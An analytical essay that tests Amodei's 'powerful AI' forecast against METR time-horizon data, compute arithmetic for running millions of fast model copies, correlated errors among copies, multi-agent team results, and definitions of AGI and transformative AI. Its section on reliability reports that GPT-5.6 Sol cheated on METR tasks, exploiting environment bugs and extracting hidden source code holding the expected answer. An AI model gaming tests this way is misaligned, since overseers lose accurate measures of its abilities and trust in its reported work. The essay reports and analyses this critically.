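Progress then sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By October 2026, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gave a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

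| Model | When METR's figure appeared | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours, corrected from 14.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure |
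| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

Amodei credited Opus 4.5 with about four hours of human work. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026) gives a wide 95% interval for the model, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR thought the upper end was probably noise from having too few long tasks.

The newest figure comes from an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a new set of tasks, some far longer than before. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, is within the earlier confidence interval, so it is not clear evidence of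 further acceleration.

Going from five hours to a 40-hour week takes three doublings (to 10, 20 and 40 hours), which is 12 months at four months per doubling or 21 months at seven. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so a one-week horizon would arrive in November 2026 at the faster rate and August 2027 at the slower one. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, after about ten months, so progress was slightly faster than the four-month rate.

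It also surprised at least one careful forecaster, who predicted in early 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The forecaster published *I underestimated AI capabilities again* about a month later, when Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would take about six months to go from one-week tasks to three-week tasks of 120 hours. They would then handle tasks lasting weeks in spring 2027, but only at 50% reliability. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is still between GPT-5's and Opus 4.5's, Astra's 80% horizon is between four and seven hours, and an 80% horizon of a full week is nine to twelve months away.

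### How reliable the figures are

METR has timed people on very few long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Even this larger set was "nearly saturated" within weeks, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR came to regard any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. The new tasks extend the range, but their human times are mostly estimates too, so "about a working week" is based mostly on how long people who know the field think the tasks would take.

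Because there are so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the result. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a little luck on the longest tasks, together with the assumed shape of the curve, can raise a model's horizon considerably. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's while its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer.

The assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with the logarithm of the time they take humans is wrong in at least one range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without this assumption and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the assumption held fairly well,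 so the criticism applies more to early progress than to progress since 2025.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which at recent rates would change the date of a one-week horizon by four or five months.

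Cheating has done more damage to these estimates. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (with an interval of 5 to 40). Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

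METR's usual rule is the right one for Amodei's definition, since an employee who copies the answer has not done the job. But the result may understate what the model could do, because a run that ended in cheating might have succeeded honestly. The high rate of cheating is also a problem for autonomy, because the longer an agent works unsupervised, the more chances it has to take a forbidden shortcut before anybody looks.

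### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR does not treat a long horizon on its tasks as proof that a model can do an employee's job. The tasks are self-contained, so neither the person nor the AI needs any background. Most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a particular project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

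Real tasks are also messier, because they involve other people and no program can grade the result. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their scores dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons had very different lengths, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. This matters because the definition covers "most relevant fields", and a model with a one-week horizon in software might have a one-hour horizon elsewhere.

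Companies' own data also suggest that models do worse on real work than METR's chart implies. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. Faisal also describes an analysis by the investor and author Ramez Naam of internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam put the 80% horizon for real work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave estimates 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly five and 11 hours.

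Some of this gap may be a difference in units, because work that takes a newcomer an hour might take an experienced engineer ten minutes. This is unlikely to explain a factor of 30 or 40. More probably, the models are much less reliable when the instructions are incomplete and the standard of success isn't written down.

The most direct test of the "smart employee" standard comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch applies to its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capability. This is one small organisation's judgement of its own kind of work. But much of that work is research and analysis on a computer, which ought to suit these models, and the models had been released within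 weeks of the test.

### Research with vague goals

In research fields such as biology, unlike in METR's original tasks, a mistake may stay hidden for years. Suppose a project has ten steps that each depend on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 80% of the time. The agent will probably finish if it can detect and repair its mistakes, but otherwise it has about an 11% chance of getting all ten steps right.

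Late feedback also makes training harder. Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and dependable way to recognise success, which nobody has for choosing a research direction.

One kind of research task does have this feedback. METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster, and the goal was a single number they could check at any time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment measured people working with AI, not AI alone.

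METR's November update also included research tasks without an answer key. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's own use, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tasks and was not surprised by the results.

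The models had improved, though. A year earlier METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar", whereas it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how long the rest of the improvement will take. Designing a test is also fairly short work, so even a good design would not show that a model could sustain its judgement over a project lasting weeks.

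Anthropic's internal results, published in June, are more favourable. gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed in a research session with the one a person had chosen. Opus 4.5's step was better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's was better 64% in April 2026. On Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, a rise of 50 percentage points.

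These figures are compatible with METR's. Choosing the next step is easier than choosing the project, because somebody has already decided what the session is for. Anthropic said that people were still better at deciding which problems matter and recognising when an approach has reached a dead end. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, similarly found that people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. This may partly reflect what users wanted to delegate. Still, Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew more about the subject, which suggests that good direction from a person remained valuable.

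### Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If the estimate is roughly right, it is the strongest evidence that AI systems can lead research in a working organisation, at least in one field.

Supervision does not disqualify Claude, since employees have supervisors too. It is less clear what "led" means. An agent has led the work in one sense if it plans the experiments, runs them and writes up the results, even if a person chose the research question. That would satisfy the autonomy clause, but it would not show that Claude can decide what is worth studying.

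Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, which is a weakness. There are no reference answers for who led a project, and METR found models worse than people at this kind of judgement. A model might easily give too much credit to whoever wrote the most code. The rise from under 1% to 26% is more informative than the 26% figure itself, because a rater that always exaggerated Claude's role by the same amount could not produce such a rise. A change in the raters, or in how much of the work they could see, might account for some of it.

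Outside evidence bears on this only indirectly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's research in October and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI's own contribution. But a lab could double its pace with AI that only carried out people's plans very quickly. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Ratings of the same projects by the researchers who worked on them would be a better check on the 26%.

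## Millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed

Amodei bases the number of copies on the computing power used for training, since the chips that trained a model can then run many copies of it. Simple arithmetic supports his figure of millions if each copy works at about human speed, but not if each is ten to a hundred times faster.

### From training to copies

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments averaging about three-quarters of a word. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations to produce a token. Training needs about 4N more per token, because the algorithm also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

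If training lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second. When the same chips generate text at 2N operations per token, they produce

(6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T tokens a second.

The size of the model cancels out, because a bigger model takes more compute to run but also needed a bigger cluster to train. The result depends on how much text the model trained on and how quickly.

Suppose a company trains a model on 50 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The leading American companies do not publish such figures, but Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025, so 50 trillion is plausible. The training cluster could then generate about 17 million tokens a second. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, the cluster could run roughly 350,000 copies.

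The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, used 380 words a minute for human thought, or about 8.4 tokens a second, which is close to the speed at which people read or listen. At that rate, each of the 350,000 copies is about six times as fast as a person, and the same cluster could run two million copies at human speed. A million copies at ten times human speed would need 84 million tokens a second, about five times what the cluster can produce. At a hundred times human speed, they would need nearly fifty times what it can produce.

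### What raises or lowers the count

Chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training it, but the formula assumes no difference. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chips must fetch the weights from memory while much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle. Companies reduce this waste by handling many users' requests together, so that one fetch serves them all. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion weights. On a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, about 870 people would have to use the model at once, with fairly short prompts, before arithmetic became the limit. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that companies get perhaps 5% to 30% of their chips' rated arithmetic when running models. If a cluster got 40% in training but 10% when running the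 model, it could run fewer than 90,000 copies instead of 350,000.

Long documents reduce the number further. For every new token, the model uses a stored record of all the preceding text, and this record takes up memory. Epoch AI estimated that all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in use at the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, they could generate only 500 million, a fortieth as many. Part of the drop comes from processing more input for each token of output. An agent two weeks into a project has a lot of text to keep in its context, so powerful AI would probably be at the low end of this range.

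Most leading open models are now sparse, meaning they use only a fraction of their weights for each token. This reduces the compute needed per token in both training and running, so N still cancels. But the same cluster can train a sparse model on more tokens in 100 days and later generate more tokens with it. The gain is smaller when running the model, because the chips' memory must still hold the weights not in use.

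Current models write long private workings before they answer, so a cluster produces fewer useful results from the same number of tokens. But training on such workings also requires a larger cluster, which can then run more copies. In an example of Steinhardt's, a model writes 32 attempts at each problem and learns from five of them, so each token of training takes as much compute as generating 8.4 tokens instead of three. A company that trained on all 50 trillion tokens this way, still in 100 days, would have enough chips to run nearly a million copies at 50 tokens a second. Real training mixes this method with others that need less compute, so the actual increase in copies is smaller.

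Companies can also run a model on more chips than they trained it on, and clusters keep growing. The computing used to train leading models has increased fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The number of copies grows more slowly, because companies usually spend extra computing partly on bigger models and partly on more text. If they split it evenly, five times the computing means about 2.2 times the text, and so about 2.2 times as many copies for a training run of the same length. At that rate, 350,000 copies would become a million in about sixteen months.

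### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

Steinhardt started from GPT-3, a 2020 model. The computing used to train it could have run it for 900 billion tokens, or about 3,400 years of human thought. He guessed 130,000 years for GPT-4 and projected 1.8 million for a leading model in 2030, with even odds that the true figure would lie between 400,000 and 10 million. The 50-trillion-token example comes to about 570,000 years, which is within his range for 2030. He also noted Holden Karnofsky's much higher estimate of 100 million copies running for a year, which assumed a training run a hundred times larger than Steinhardt's.

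In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips were already producing about 19 trillion tokens a day for GPT-5. A person thinking at 380 words a minute thinks through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which reduces the equivalent to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches into an estimate of seven million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A third approach, which compares the chips' computing power with a guess at the brain's, gives only about 100,000.

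Nearly all this disagreement is about how to convert machine output into human work. Epoch counted workers only for tasks that GPT-5 could do, so seven million is not an estimate of how many jobs GPT-5 could have filled.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimated that worldwide capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold over the past year, while raw computing had grown 2.6-fold. If OpenAI's capacity grew at the same rate as worldwide agent capacity, the seven million would now be about 32 million. That figure counts workers with eight-hour days, so the same capacity could run about a million copies around the clock at ten times human speed. This would just reach the bottom of Amodei's range, but only with a model that needs as little computing as GPT-5. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction.

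The chips are also already in use. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold. A company that wanted to put a million copies to work on biology would have to turn away customers or outbid them.

### Falling costs and the first geniuses

The cost of a given level of ability is falling much faster than the number of chips is growing. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, 725 times less.

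Prices fall fastest when a level of ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and does not free any chips. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* raises another doubt, because developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate expensive ones, and these imitations do disproportionately well on benchmarks but fail more easily on other tasks.

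Meanwhile, *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the best models available at any given time have become more expensive to run because they use more computing for each problem. The first system to meet the laureate standard will probably be expensive too. If a company could run only 20,000 copies of it at first, and the computing needed per copy then fell 13-fold a year, the same chips could run 260,000 copies after one year and over three million after two. The definition requires millions of copies as well as laureate-level ability, so the 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast might begin a year or more after the first laureate-level system appears.

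### How fast is one copy?

Amodei bases his range of 10 to 100 times human speed on how quickly a model reads or writes a page of text. A person reading 300 words a minute needs 100 seconds for a 500-word page. His figure for a model is about two seconds, which is about 50 times faster. The multiple for writing depends on which human activity is used for comparison. At his figure of twenty seconds a page, a model writes 1,500 words a minute. That is about nine times the speed of speech, four times Steinhardt's figure for thought, and 180 times the speed of someone who takes an hour to write a good page.

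Even the figure for thought is debatable. People seem to think in flashes of a few words, and Steinhardt cites research that puts the rate at about 4,200 words a minute when these flashes are expanded into full sentences. At that rate, a model writing 1,500 words a minute is slower than human thought. Forecasters also use different baselines. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI development, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. It equates that speed with 500 words a second, which is nearly 80 times human speed by Steinhardt's original figure for thought.

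How soon a copy finishes its work matters more for Amodei's forecast than how fast it writes. GPT-5 used 100,000 to one million tokens for an hour of human work, which would take between 33 minutes and five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second. So a copy that writes six times faster than human thought might finish a little sooner than a person or much later. METR found that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, which is still short of the ten times at the low end of Amodei's range. Their speed suggests that successful runs need fewer tokens, or that the models ran faster than 50 tokens a second.

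Companies can buy more speed by spreading each copy over more chips, at some cost in efficiency. By Steinhardt's rule, making each copy k² times faster divides the cluster's total output by k, so the number of copies falls by a factor of k³. Applied to the 50-trillion-token example, with 50 tokens a second as the most efficient speed, the rule gives these figures:

| Speed of each copy, relative to human thought | Tokens a second per copy | Number of copies |
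|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.4 | 2.1 million |
| 6 times | 50 | 350,000 |
| 10 times | 84 | 160,000 |
| 100 times | 840 | 5,000 |

The 5,000 fast copies do about a quarter as much total thinking as the two million slow ones, but they would be better for a long proof in which every step depends on the last. The slow copies would be better for checking a million separate files. Steinhardt made his estimate in 2023 and warned that newer chips might leave less room to trade number of copies for speed.

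Amodei's January 2026 thought experiment goes well beyond these figures, with 50 million geniuses who are either hundreds of times or ten times as fast as people. At 200 times the speed of human thought, 50 million copies would need 84 billion tokens a second, more than four times Epoch's highest estimate of what all the world's Blackwell chips could supply at the end of 2025. At ten times human speed, they would need 4.2 billion, which those chips could supply with short prompts but not with long ones.

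He does not explain how the two speeds fit together. The higher speed may describe thinking and the lower one finished work. Suppose a person spends a tenth of a job waiting for software, which runs no faster for an AI. A copy that did everything else 200 times faster would finish the job a little under ten times faster, and waiting for laboratory experiments could slow it far more. Ten is therefore the more useful number for estimating how much the country could get done.

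### How many independent minds?

People in a real country make different mistakes because they have had different teachers and experiences. Copies of one model differ only in their instructions, the text they have processed during the session, and the randomness in how they generate text.

A standard formula in statistics shows how much this matters when copies pool their judgement. Suppose n copies estimate the same quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. The average of their answers is as accurate as the average of

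n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent judges, a hundred are worth about nine, and a million are worth ten. No number of copies can be worth more than 1/ρ.

A discovery needs only one success among many attempts, but correlation between the copies' attempts limits the benefit of adding copies here too. Suppose a model solves 1% of hard problems on a single attempt. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a thousand copies would almost certainly solve any given problem. But the 1% could also mean that the model succeeds half the time on 2% of the problems and never on the others. Then a thousand copies would solve only that 2%, and so would a million. GPT-5's uneven results on METR's tasks were partly of this kind.

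Experiments suggest that the correlation is high. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of a single model should agree even more than these different models, which often came from different companies. Amodei similarly argues, in discussing safety, that AI companies' systems may fail in a correlated way because the companies use similar training methods.

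Models repeat ideas as well as errors. Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver" (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025). Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates (*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 2024). A better model or more varied instructions might yield more distinct ideas, but a research programme that relied on a million copies each having a different idea would need a way to make their ideas differ.

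Correlation between copies doesn't matter much when they have different jobs. A million copies debugging a million unrelated programs do nearly a million times the work of one. But correlation makes extra copies less useful when they check each other's work, vote on a judgement, or all look for a new approach to the same problem, and research involves a good deal of all three.

### Teams of agents

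Agents that work together can do much better than one agent if the task divides easily. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a team in which a lead agent gave search tasks to several others. The team beat a single agent by 90% on Anthropic's own test of research questions, such as who sits on the boards of a long list of companies. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and Anthropic found on a related test that the number of tokens explained most of the differences in performance. A single agent using as many tokens as the team might have closed much of the gap.

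Yubin Kim and colleagues controlled for this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) by giving single agents and four types of team the same tools and token budgets. They tested 180 combinations of model, team and task. A team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where members could examine different figures separately. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams also tended not to help once a single agent could do about 45% of a task. Agents that worked separately and unchecked let many more errors through than agents with a coordinator.

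These experiments used small teams. Cursor, a company that makes coding software, ran hundreds of agents at once and described the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). At first the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. With no agent in charge, they also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then made some agents planners and others workers, and together they wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week.

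A month later, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), he reports that the compiler cost about $20,000 to produce and could compile the Linux operating system. The copies worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. But compiling Linux was effectively one enormous task, and the copies all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 copies were no better than one. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that the copies worked on different bugs even though they were as correlated as before.

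That took a person's ingenuity, and larger numbers of agents still seem to need a lot of supervision. Tunguz, an investor who summarised a report by OpenAI on its own use of agents, writes that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing bought about three times the hours of work. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Comparing spending with hours is crude, because some of the money may have gone on harder work or more expensive models. But if the relationship were steady, each doubling of spending would add less than a quarter to the hours of work. OpenAI's researchers evidently think the extra work is worth having, since Epoch AI found that the researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026.

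### What copies can do that people cannot

Copies also have advantages over a human workforce. Scientists need years of study before they can contribute, but a new copy starts with everything the model knows, and a company can create a hundred thousand copies as soon as it has the chips to run them. Specialists are almost as easy to produce, because once developers have trained one copy further in, say, protein chemistry, they can replace any number of the others with duplicates of it.

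Copies can share what they learn in a way that people can't. If a million copies each worked for a day, developers could combine the resulting changes to their weights and apply them to every copy. Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, puts this at about 2,500 years of human experience a day. So far, companies have mostly done this by training a new version of the model, which delays the benefit by weeks or months. In the meantime, copies can exchange notes as human colleagues do, but faster. Pooled learning also makes the copies more alike, and a mistaken lesson would reach all of them at once.

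A company can also duplicate a copy partway through a job. Suppose a copy has spent two days reading everything known about a disease and has found 50 plausible explanations. The company can make 50 duplicates that all retain that reading, and have each pursue a different explanation. A human team could divide up the explanations too, but all 50 members would have to do the reading first.

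## How powerful AI differs from AGI, transformative AI and automated science

Unlike powerful AI, the other well-known milestones for advanced AI don't specify how many copies of a system must run. They differ from powerful AI in other ways too, and the differences are large enough that two people who agree about everything a system can do could still disagree about whether a milestone has been reached.

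The milestones measure different things. Some measure ability, meaning what a system could do if someone gave it the work. Others measure deployment, meaning the work people actually give it, or effect, meaning how much the world changes as a result. Powerful AI and most versions of AGI measure ability, while transformative AI usually measures effect.

### Three definitions of AGI

METR traces one early definition of AGI to a 1997 discussion of international security. That definition required systems to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Today's best-known version is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

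"Outperform" could describe either ability or deployment. A system that could do most work better than people but had not been deployed would qualify only if the word describes ability. The charter also leaves open whether physical work counts and whether the system must be cheaper than people. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which draws on reporting by The Information, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft added a requirement that the systems earn early investors around $100 billion.

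*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), replaces the single threshold with a scale that rates a general system by its performance on most non-physical tasks. An "Emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The tasks must include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but the researchers don't list the tasks or say what share a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on this work with a taxonomy of human cognition, because existing tests cover too little of it and compare AI with people too loosely.

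Morris and colleagues rate a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, because people may choose to give a very capable system little autonomy.

"Levels of AGI" says that Competent AGI matches most earlier definitions and that OpenAI's is closer to Virtuoso. Powerful AI must be at least Virtuoso, since Nobel laureates are well above the 99th percentile of people trained in their fields. If the interface requirement means being more skilled than the best humans, powerful AI is Superhuman. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects powerful AI in 2028 could therefore be predicting systems three levels apart.

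*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower standard and a more exact test. It defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. These come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. A score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

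GPT-5 already scored the full 10% for mathematics, which the test covers only up to calculus. The model that settled the invariant subspace problem a year later could not have scored higher in mathematics, so the test does not measure the kind of progress that matters most for powerful AI.

Powerful AI could also conceivably score below 100%, since nothing on Amodei's list obviously requires a sense of rhythm. Memory is a harder case. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long context windows to make up for this a "contortion". They argue that this workaround would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, powerful AI would need real long-term memory. GPT-6 Astra, which keeps notes between context windows and has a time horizon of about a working week, makes their argument look weaker but doesn't refute it,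 because an agent may need only hours for a task that takes a person a week.

### High-level machine intelligence and superintelligence

Surveys of AI researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term whose meaning has changed a good deal. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used it for the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI for "human-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that is better than humans at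 every cognitive task. Unlike the 2024 definition, this one leaves out physical tasks and doesn't require machines to cost less than human workers.

Small changes in wording can change forecasts greatly. Grace and colleagues also asked when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, this should happen at about the same time as their HLMI, yet the combined forecasts for the two were about 70 years apart. The researchers don't know why. Thinking about particular jobs, such as surgeon, may have changed people's answers, or respondents may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Because forecasts can depend this much on wording, a forecast of HLMI is a poor substitute for a forecast of powerful AI.

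In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined the term as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An older wording is closer to Amodei's: "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted from another survey in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017). Both are stricter than the laureate standard, which requires the system to be smarter, but not necessarily much smarter, and only in most relevant fields.

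One copy of powerful AI could therefore fall short of superintelligence, but the whole country of copies might qualify, because Bostrom also recognised superintelligence that comes from speed or from combining many lesser minds.

### Transformative AI and PASTA

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effect on society, whatever abilities it had. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines it as AI that brings about a change at least as important as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

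He also gave a detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. The first is to be able to do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with such a transition. The second is to be able to do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or over half of world wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people. The third is to be a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

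The change he had in mind is enormous. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) fairly objects that it is far from obvious what would count as "comparable". Ability alone wouldn't bring about such a change. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains, a general technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

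Karnofsky later put more emphasis on ability. His *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can "essentially automate all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or a collection of specialised ones, with some writing papers, some checking them for errors and others managing the work.

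PASTA is the concept most similar to powerful AI. Karnofsky, like Amodei after him, wanted to avoid the unwanted associations of "AGI", and he expected the systems to copy themselves and run at different speeds. The similarity may not be a coincidence, because Amodei was one of the three technical advisers with whom Karnofsky had discussed transformative AI most in 2016. But Karnofsky doesn't require genius-level ability, or specify the number of copies or the size of the speed-up.

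In the table, a dash means that the definition does not mention the property.

| Milestone | Human standard | Breadth | Autonomy | Number and speed of copies | Physical work | Required effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel laureate | Most relevant fields | Tasks of hours, days or weeks | Millions, at 10 to 100 times human speed | No body, but can control equipment | None |
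| OpenAI's AGI | Outperforms humans | Most economically valuable work | "Highly autonomous" | – | Unclear | Unclear |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Separate scale | – | Not required | None |
| AGI, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | – | Human speed on simple tasks | Not required | None |
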